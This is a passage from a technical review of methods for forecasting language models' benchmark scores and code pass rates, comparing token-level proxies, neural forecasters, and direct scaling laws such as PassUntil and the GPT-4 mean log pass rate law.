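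Patel and colleagues say the inverse-frequency weights emphasize rare tokens, such as technical terms and key numbers. If frequency means a share of all tokens, as in this example, the effect is tiny. The weights range from 0.96 to 0.999, and equal weights would give 0.40 instead of 0.39.

Two other papers support using ranks. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) argues that the correct token's rank is more robust than its probability, because changing the sampling temperature alters probabilities but not their order. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) found that how often the correct token is among a model's top predictions follows a power law in model size, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. Ranks still depend on wording, however, so a model that would have started a sentence with "Altogether" gets no credit when the reference text starts it with "So".

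### Ranking 18 unrelated models

Patel and colleagues first used the statistics to rank the 18 reasoning models mentioned earlier, which have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were AIME and HMMT (mathematics competitions), GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge), and USACO. Three open-weight reasoning models wrote the expert solutions. The researchers used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution because this worked better than using the full text. They did not remove solutions that reached a wrong answer.

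They held out two benchmarks at a time and chose a ranking rule using the scores of a random 60% of the models on the other four. They then compared the rule's ranking of all 18 models with their actual scores on the held-out benchmarks.

| Ranking rule | Mean rank correlation, six benchmarks | Rank correlation, USACO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.39 |
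| Best single statistic | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Best combination of three | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The correlation of 0.78 on USACO is encouraging, because USACO programs have to pass tests and the ranking rule never used USACO scores. But comparing the linear combination's 0.81 with rBridge's 0.33 overstates the advantage of the new statistics, because the combination was learned from other benchmark scores and rBridge is a fixed formula. The single statistic's 0.54 is a fairer comparison, because those scores were used only to choose it from 80 options.

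Scores on the other four benchmarks are also informative by themselves, since a model that does well on AIME will probably do well on HMMT, but the baselines don't include a ranking by average score on those four. Half of the 18 models are built on Qwen3, so they are less varied than their number suggests. When the researchers learned the combination from only one benchmark, its mean correlation fell to between about 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used.

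### Two verdicts on rBridge

Koh and colleagues found that rBridge predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to within 1.4 points on average, while Patel and colleagues found that it was slightly worse than web-text loss at ranking models. These results are compatible because the tasks are different. Koh and colleagues followed one family of models, with the same architecture and data source, as the amount of training data grew. The probabilities these models gave different wordings therefore probably changed gradually, and a fitted curve could account for the changes. A higher likelihood of GPT-4o's reasoning then mostly meant that a model was better trained.

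Patel and colleagues compared models from six families with six kinds of later training, some of which involved imitating another model's reasoning. A model can assign a low probability to an expert's solution because it has learned a different style, even if it solves the problem more often than other models. Fitting an increasing or decreasing curve to the proxy can't correct the ranking, because the curve either preserves the order or reverses it completely. The HumanEval comparison between Olmo 3 7B and NCP-ArchPreview showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

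The experiments also used different texts. Koh and colleagues say they did not test their method on models that write long reasoning, the kind Patel and colleagues used as experts. The rBridge scores in the ranking of 18 models come from Patel and colleagues' own reproduction.

Both teams got good results with token-level proxies on the *DataDecide* corpora, where the training recipe is fixed. Koh and colleagues used rBridge with models of fewer than 100 million parameters and ordered 80.8% of corpus pairs correctly for ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Patel and colleagues used frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy and ordered over 85% of pairs correctly for the average of ten multiple-choice tests, with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Their statistic was the best of the 80 statistics on this testbed, so its lead over rBridge is probably somewhat inflated.

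### Forecasts over an 18-fold range of compute

Patel and colleagues also tested how well early checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B predict its later accuracy. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted accuracy against a token-level statistic using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million. They chose the statistic by fitting each candidate's trend on the first half of these early checkpoints and keeping the candidate that best predicted the second half.

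The token-level statistic had an average error of 2.4 points of accuracy, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on web-text loss and 5.5 for one based directly on compute. On HellaSwag, its error was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss and 10.5 for compute. But it was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC Easy, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

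All ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, and all the forecasts are for the final checkpoint of one model. The curves for the statistic and for loss appear to use values measured at that checkpoint, which a forecaster wouldn't have in advance, whereas the compute curve needs only the planned number of steps.

Patel and colleagues tested whether the statistics themselves can be extrapolated, but on different benchmarks. On the six hard reasoning tests, power laws fitted to the first 350,000 steps predicted the chosen statistics at step 1.3 million with an average error of 3% of their range. The researchers did not forecast accuracy on those tests, so their evidence covers the first stage on hard reasoning problems and the second stage on multiple-choice tests, but not a complete forecast of generated answers.

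The selection procedure chose a different statistic for each of the ten multiple-choice tests, though nine of these statistics measure how often the expert's token is among the top predictions. Even when chosen using all the scores, the best single statistic for ranking the 18 models had a mean correlation of only 0.62. Choosing from 80 options also makes chance matches more likely, and Patel and colleagues say they have not systematically tested how sensitive the results are to the selection settings.

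### Learning the weights or the whole mapping

Researchers can learn token weights from benchmark scores instead of choosing them from a fixed list. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, add a small scoring layer to a language model to weight each token in a validation text. A sigmoid converts the weighted loss into accuracy. Training alternates between fitting the sigmoid and adjusting the weights, holding the other fixed each time.

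Ge and colleagues used 550 examples and scores from more than 50 open models on benchmarks including GSM8K. They fitted on the smaller models in each series and tested on the larger ones. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, or typical errors of about three points. This is evidence that a weighted loss can predict scores across families, not only rankings. But the scoring layer probably has thousands of parameters, and Ge and colleagues had only about 50 scores per benchmark to fit them, so the weights may work poorly on models unlike those used in training.

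*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted curve with NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters. Its first input is the probabilities that the model being forecast assigns to 256,000 tokens of web text, which convolutional layers compress into a single vector. Its second input is the model's past benchmark accuracies and the amount of compute between them. For example, given an accuracy of 40%, a gap of one unit of compute, an accuracy of 46% and a gap of eight units, NeuNeu predicts the accuracy eight units after the second measurement. It outputs five quantiles, which give a median forecast and a range.

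Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 *DataDecide* runs (six model sizes on 24 corpora), each with accuracies on 66 tasks. They then used it to predict the rest of each new run from the first 20%. The new runs included runs with a different random seed, a corpus left out of training, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, or a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers.

NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve from web-text loss to accuracy. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. Its 10% to 90% range contained 77.6% of the true accuracies, close to the intended 80%. When Hu and colleagues left 13 tasks out of training, NeuNeu's error on them was still lower than that of logistic curves fitted directly to those tasks.

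Unlike NeuNeu, the logistic curve receives the true future loss. But the same curve is applied to every run, whereas NeuNeu uses the new run's own past accuracies. The logistic curve's error was about four times as high on Pythia and the mixed architecture as on a new random seed, another sign that mappings shift between model families. Past accuracies alone don't explain NeuNeu's advantage, because LC-PFN, an existing general-purpose network for extrapolating learning curves, also received the first 20% of each run and did only about as well as the logistic curve.

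A version of the network that used only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve by learning how accuracy typically changes during training. Adding token probabilities contributed only the other 10%. Replacing them with average probabilities gave no benefit over accuracies alone, which supports the claim that averaging discards useful information.

*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a language model to predict results from a description of the training configuration. Its training data cover only models with up to 430 million parameters, and the paper calls the work a proof of concept.

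Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks and note that generative tasks may behave differently. Their method, NeuNeu, also needs informative scores early in the run. If a model solves none of HumanEval's problems in the first fifth of training, its accuracy history is all zeros, and NeuNeu would have to rely on the token probabilities, which contributed least in these tests.

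## Forecasting the pass rate without a likelihood proxy

Forecasters can also extrapolate the pass rate directly. This requires no reference solution or mapping from likelihood to pass rate, but the small models must sometimes succeed.

### GPT-4 and the mean log pass rate

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in 2023, gives the law as

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\bigr] = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

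where the average runs over a set $P$ of HumanEval problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants ($k$ is an exponent here, not a number of attempts).

The left side is an average of logarithms, which can differ greatly from the logarithm of the average. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Its ordinary pass rate is 45%, but the average of the two logarithms is −3.5, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 3%. If a larger model passes the harder problem 1% of the time, the ordinary pass rate rises by less than half a point, while the geometric mean rises to 9.5%. An accurate forecast of the mean log pass rate therefore doesn't give the benchmark score unless the forecaster also knows how the pass rates are distributed across the problems.

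Grouping problems by difficulty shrinks the gap between the ordinary and geometric means of their pass rates. For example, two problems with pass rates of 20% and 40% have an ordinary mean of 30% and a geometric mean of 28%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The published plot shows the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest bucket. The report gives no error figures and doesn't describe a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

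A single pass rate of zero would make the average infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once within a large sampling budget. This excludes the problems that are hardest to forecast, and it can bias the trend. Suppose the smallest model's true pass rate on a problem is 1 in 100,000, and the budget is 10,000 attempts. The problem has about a 10% chance of staying in the set, and if it stays, the measured pass rate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate. Inflated pass rates for the weakest models make the fitted trend too flat. OpenAI didn't publish its sampling budget, so outsiders can't tell how large this bias was.

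### Sampling until something passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that built NeuNeu, tried to measure such tiny pass rates directly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until $r$ of them pass and estimates the pass rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the total number of attempts. An easy problem takes a few attempts and a hard one takes thousands. The researchers set $r$ to 1 or 2 and capped attempts at 10,000 per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

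The estimate $r/K$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, but it is biased upward when $r$ is small. For $r = 1$ and a true pass rate $p$, its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p},$$

which is 4.7% for a true pass rate of 1%. With $r = 2$, the estimate for a rare success is about twice the true rate on average. The bias may have been small in practice. All the pass rates that the paper lists for two HumanEval problems are multiples of 1/1,600, so the researchers probably drew at least 1,600 attempts on these problems instead of stopping at the first success.

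They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They then fitted

$$\text{pass rate}(N) = \exp\left(-c\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

to all but the largest model in each series and predicted the pass rate of the largest. Their derivation of this formula assumes that one correct answer is far more probable than all the others. That is a poor description of code, so the formula's main support is that it fits.

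The researchers fitted a single curve to the average pass rate. They also fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the predictions. In Emoji Movie, the model must name films from rows of emoji, and in Date Understanding it must work out a date from a short text.

| Task | Measured pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
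| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the forecast in the top row, which was off by 0.05% of the true value, but the same method was off by 2% to 19% in the other three rows. The method also relies partly on likelihoods. When a problem had too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues applied two-stage prediction to that problem, with the loss on the reference answer as the proxy. They fitted the relationship between loss and pass rate on easier problems, predicted each hard problem's loss for the largest model, and converted it into a pass rate. The forecasts from one curve use only pass rates, and they were off by 9%, 21%, 9% and 9%.

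Fitting each problem separately makes sense because pass rates rise at very different speeds on different problems. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. A curve fitted to the average mostly follows the easy problems, where pass rates soon have little room left to rise.

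The largest model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next largest, so the test shows that tiny pass rates follow a trend but not how far the trend extends.

The sampling is feasible for models this small. If all 164 HumanEval problems reached the cap and each attempt took 300 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would need about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or half a percent of its training compute. For the smallest model, the share would be about 23%. Sampling would take a larger share of hardware time than of FLOPs, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does. But the average number of attempts is $r/p$, so each tenfold drop in the pass rate requires ten times as much compute.

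A count of rare successes also includes lucky ones. On Emoji Movie, an answer passed if it contained the film's title, so a weak model could easily pass by chance when the title was a common word, such as "It". The researchers removed nine of the 50 films for this reason. They don't apply PassUntil to multiple-choice tests, because successes from guessing would hide any small improvement.

### Tasks that improve faster than the law

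Under the PassUntil law, $\ln(-\ln(\text{pass rate}))$ is a straight line in $\ln N$. Hu and colleagues also plotted eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. On five of the eight, the line bent downward, so the models improved faster with size than the law predicts, and a forecast from the small models would have been too low.

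Two simple cases show how a curve can bend either way. If a task has several steps and all must succeed, the probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

$$-\ln P = \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}.$$

As models grow, the step that improves most slowly comes to dominate the sum, so progress falls behind the early trend. If the model instead has several separate ways to solve the task and uses whichever works best,

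$$-\ln P = \min_i\, c_i N^{-\alpha_i},$$

and a method that improves quickly can eventually overtake one that improves slowly.

Suppose one method's success rate $P$ follows $-\ln P = 10\,N^{-0.1}$ and another's follows $-\ln P = 100\,N^{-0.5}$, with $N$ measured in multiples of the smallest model's size. The first method is better until $N$ reaches about 316. At $N = 100$, it succeeds 0.18% of the time, and the second succeeds 0.0045% of the time. Extrapolating the first method to $N = 10{,}000$ gives a pass rate of 1.9%, but the second method succeeds 37% of the time at that size. Measuring the small models more precisely wouldn't help, because the second method contributes almost nothing to their scores.

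A smooth version of this explanation with two methods fitted the five tasks well, but it has more constants than the straight line. The researchers describe their test of it as superficial, and they fitted these tasks without forecasting them.

### A law from compute to score with two constants

Krajewski and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, use nearly the same formula with training compute in place of model size:

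$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

$Q$ is the score as a fraction, and each benchmark has its own $A$ and $\alpha$. Unlike OpenAI's law for GPT-4, this law takes the logarithm of the average score, so it forecasts the score that developers normally report. The compute law that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to Pythia has a constant term that this formula omits.

Two scores are enough to see how it works. Suppose a model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs scores 10% and one trained with $10^{21}$ scores 25%. The negative logarithms are 2.303 and 1.386, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.602. Another tenfold increase gives

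$$1.386 \times 0.602 = 0.835, \qquad Q = e^{-0.835} \approx 43\%.$$

The same step gives 61% at $10^{23}$ FLOPs and 74% at $10^{24}$. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped: it is steepest at a score of $1/e$, or about 37%, and levels off at 100%. Because this shape is fixed, two constants determine the whole curve.

A forecast from only two measurements is sensitive to error in either one. A score of 25%, measured with one attempt at each HumanEval problem, has a standard error of 3.4 points, and an error of that size in the second score changes the forecast from 43% to 36% or 50%. Krajewski and colleagues had far more data, from 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For the main test, they used models with 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and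 forecast the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

They also drop runs that score less than five points above chance, because small scores are noisy. For LBPP they lower the cutoff to two points, since all their models did poorly on it.

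The table gives the forecast errors on the five benchmarks with generated answers. It also gives the errors of a broken neural scaling law, a more flexible formula with six constants that allows a bend in the trend.

| Benchmark | Error in points | Relative error | Relative error of the law with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQS | 1.7 | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 13.9% |
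| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 13.4% | 6.7% |

Across all twelve benchmarks, the average relative error was 4.7% for the simple law and 5.0% for the flexible one. The simple law's average was 8.3% on the five benchmarks above and 2.1% on the other seven. Its forecasts of code pass rates were good, falling within two percentage points, but they covered less than a tenfold increase in compute.

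The fitting procedure can matter as much as the formula. In an appendix, the researchers add an adjustable ceiling and fit the law with a different method. The fitted ceiling for LBPP was 100%, which makes the formula identical to the original, yet the error fell from 13.4% to 6.2%. HumanEval's error fell to 3.8%, and GSM8K's rose to 11.0%. The fitted ceiling for WebQS was a less sensible 51%. The models used in that fit all scored far below 100%, so their results gave little information about the maximum.

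The law is also specific to a training mixture. When the researchers trained models only on C4, scores on code and mathematics stayed near zero, so there was no trend to fit.

### Other training lengths and repeated attempts

The basic law applies only when all models have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. To cover other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues give parameters and training tokens separate terms:

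$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They tested this on runs above $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and on all models with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The average relative error was 6.4%.

For repeated attempts at code problems, they use

$$\ln(-\ln Q) = \ln A + \alpha \ln C + \beta \ln k + \delta \ln C \ln k,$$

where $Q$ is now pass@k. (The exponent $\alpha$ is negative in this version.) The last term lets extra attempts help strong models more than weak ones, in the sense that $-\ln Q$ falls faster with $k$. They fitted the formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. On the remaining results, the average error was 2.8 points, or 7.9% in relative terms.

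The support for this formula is empirical. The paper motivates it with a lower bound on pass@k, $kq\,e^{-kq}$, where $q$ is the success rate of one attempt. But this bound goes to zero as $k$ grows, while pass@k goes to one, and the derivation also has a sign error in the $\ln k$ term. The formula can't hold if every problem is equally hard. With a success rate of 20% on every problem, pass@10 is 89% and pass@100 is essentially 100%, which is much faster than any power of $k$ gives. Pass@k rises more slowly when a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so the formula's constants probably depend on that mixture.

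### The comparison with two-stage forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their law with two-stage forecasts that use NLL as the proxy. The average relative error was 2.0% for the simple law and 2.7% for the law with a bend. The two-stage forecasts had errors of 6.4% with a sigmoid mapping and 6.7% with a straight line.

The paper describes these as averages over all benchmarks, but 2.0% is much lower than the 4.7% average over all twelve. The errors it lists for single benchmarks suggest an explanation:

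| Benchmarks in the average | Simple law | Law with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 4.72% | 4.96% |
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag | 1.96% | 2.71% |
| Published comparison with two-stage forecasts | 1.96% | 2.71% |

The standard deviations of these five errors also match the published ones, 1.20 and 2.57. The comparison therefore almost certainly covers only these five benchmarks, which are all multiple-choice, and includes no exact-match task or code pass rate. It is evidence that a direct law can beat a two-stage forecast on the tests for which researchers developed the two-stage method. The paper also shows that the direct law works fairly well for generated answers, but it doesn't show that a two-stage forecast would do worse on them.

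The same limit applies to the paper's finding that the choice of proxy hardly matters. The researchers fitted a logistic curve from each of several proxies to accuracy on the same five benchmarks and MMLU. Nearly all the curves had an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.9997. But none of the six benchmarks requires a generated answer, so the result doesn't help someone choose between a final answer, a worked solution and a reference program.

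A high $R^2$ is also unsurprising here, because the models share one recipe and almost anything that improves with compute will correlate with their accuracy. Differences between proxies appear when forecasters extrapolate from the proxies, as in the OLMo ladder, where task cross-entropy gave poorer forecasts.

### Do the errors compound?

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of two-stage forecasts to compounding, meaning that the mapping amplifies errors in the predicted NLL. A steep mapping can do this, but the paper doesn't report the errors of the two stages separately, so it doesn't show whether the larger errors came from the predicted NLL or from the mapping.

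One published result points toward the mapping. The paper says that two-stage forecasts often fit the training data better than the direct laws and then fail when extrapolated. Its averages show the reverse:

| Method | Typical error on the models used for fitting | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple law | 1.1 points | 0.986 |
| Law with a bend | 0.7 points | 0.993 |
| Two stages, sigmoid mapping | 1.7 points | 0.974 |
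| Two stages, straight-line mapping | 2.3 points | 0.943 |

On individual benchmarks such as ARC Challenge, the sigmoid version fit better than the law with a bend. On average, though, the two-stage curves had larger errors than the direct laws even on the small models. Compounding may have added to this error, but a curve of the wrong shape would also explain it.

Other studies don't show whether one stage or two is better either. On the OLMo ladder, neither stage was consistently less accurate than the other. In *DataDecide*, fitting the combined formula in one step was far less accurate than fitting it in two. The number of constants in that one-step formula, seven, doesn't by itself explain its poor accuracy, because the law with a bend has six and still beat both two-stage forecasts.

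The extrapolation distance and the small models' starting scores probably matter too. The direct laws extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 from models that already scored well above chance, while the OLMo ladder's forecasts extrapolated much further. But Krajewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with lower limits on the compute of the small models, and the direct laws stayed accurate at lower limits than the two-stage forecasts did. This is good evidence for their method on multiple-choice tests, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on GSM8K or HumanEval with a well-chosen reference text.

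### Forecasts from other benchmark scores

Another option is to predict a hard benchmark from scores on easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three sums explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone nearly 80%. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

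The forecast uses these three numbers, $S$, in place of a likelihood:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S + w),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ by model family, but $\beta$ and $w$ are the same for all families. If two families gain one unit of capability per tenfold increase in compute and one starts half a unit ahead, that family needs only about a third as much compute to reach the same level. Once their capabilities are equal, the method predicts the same score on the target benchmark.

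Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with up to $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs and tested them on 30 models with more compute. They chose four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, including word unscrambling and three-digit subtraction. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit and removed GSM8K from the inputs, because the task would otherwise have been too easy to predict. The forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute, which isn't comparable across model families. They also published their fitted formulas before checking them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well.

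They used the same approach for two benchmarks of autonomous agents, holding out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. The forecasts were accurate even though the models in the fit were much weaker. HumanEval scores had a large weight in both fits. This is encouraging for complex tasks, but one or two test models per benchmark are too few to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

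The main obstacle for developers is that the method needs the new model's scores on the other benchmarks, which don't exist before training. A developer could train smaller models from the same family, extrapolate $S$ from their compute, and then apply the shared curve. That would again be a two-stage forecast, with benchmark scores as the proxy, and it would still need a stable link between proxy and target. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws don't translate directly to pretraining. The laws also don't account for contamination, which could raise a family's scores on the familiar benchmarks without improving it on the target.

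### The score attainable after post-training

A base model's pass rate may also be the wrong target if the developer plans a lot of further training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how high a score developers have reached by post-training models with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and over 2,000 new ones, covering models released from 2022 to 2026.

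One method fits a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute to each benchmark's scores, placing the curve near the top of the scores instead of through the middle. The fit penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as much as a score equally far below it. The curve therefore estimates the 98th percentile, so about 2% of models with a given amount of compute should score higher.

At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, the estimates are 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA. They reflect what a very good post-training recipe has achieved, so a developer with an ordinary recipe should expect lower scores. Base models scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so on those two benchmarks a forecast for the base model would be little help in predicting the score after post-training.

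Zhang and colleagues tested each curve by fitting it to models from one period and checking it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the MATH problems, too many newer models scored above the curve, because post-training for mathematics kept improving. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error in the share below the curve was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignores compute. These errors don't measure how many points a forecast of a model's score misses by.

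The tests also stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so they don't show whether the curves can predict larger models. None of the six benchmarks measures a code pass rate. The method is more useful to a developer who wants to know what competitors with similar compute have achieved than to one planning a run larger than any before.

### When every small model scores zero

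A score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding. If a model fails 164 attempts in a row, its true pass rate could still be as high as 1.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, or it could be one in a billion. A direct law needs the actual value. Suppose a model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs scores zero on HumanEval, and one with $10^{21}$ has a pass rate of 2%. The simple law then gives these forecasts for $10^{23}$ FLOPs:

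| True pass rate at $10^{20}$ FLOPs | Forecast at $10^{23}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 49% |
| 0.0001% | 73% |

More sampling can separate these cases. If the $10^{21}$ model also scored zero, the forecaster would have no trend until one of the models passed something. But on three of the eight BIG-Bench pattern tasks, the smallest PassUntil models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts per question.

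The methods depend on nonzero scores in different ways:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | If every small model scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's mean log pass rate | Problems that every small model solves at least once | No problems remain in the fit |
| PassUntil | The same training recipe at several sizes, and many attempts per problem | More attempts may reveal a trend, at a rapidly rising cost |
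| Krajewski and colleagues | Several models clearly above chance, trained on one data mixture | No scores remain in the fit |
| Ruan and colleagues | Other benchmark scores for the new model, or a trend from its family | Still possible if other developers' models pass |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many post-trained models with known pretraining compute | Still possible if other developers' models pass, within their range of compute |

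Using a likelihood proxy solves only part of this problem. The likelihood of a reference solution gives a smooth trend even when no program passes, but fitting the mapping from likelihood to pass rate also requires pass rates above zero. The forecaster must get these from stronger models, or from easier problems as Hu and colleagues did, and assume that the same relationship holds for the hard problems. If no model has passed any of the problems, the forecaster can predict that the likelihood will improve but has no data on when the first program will pass.
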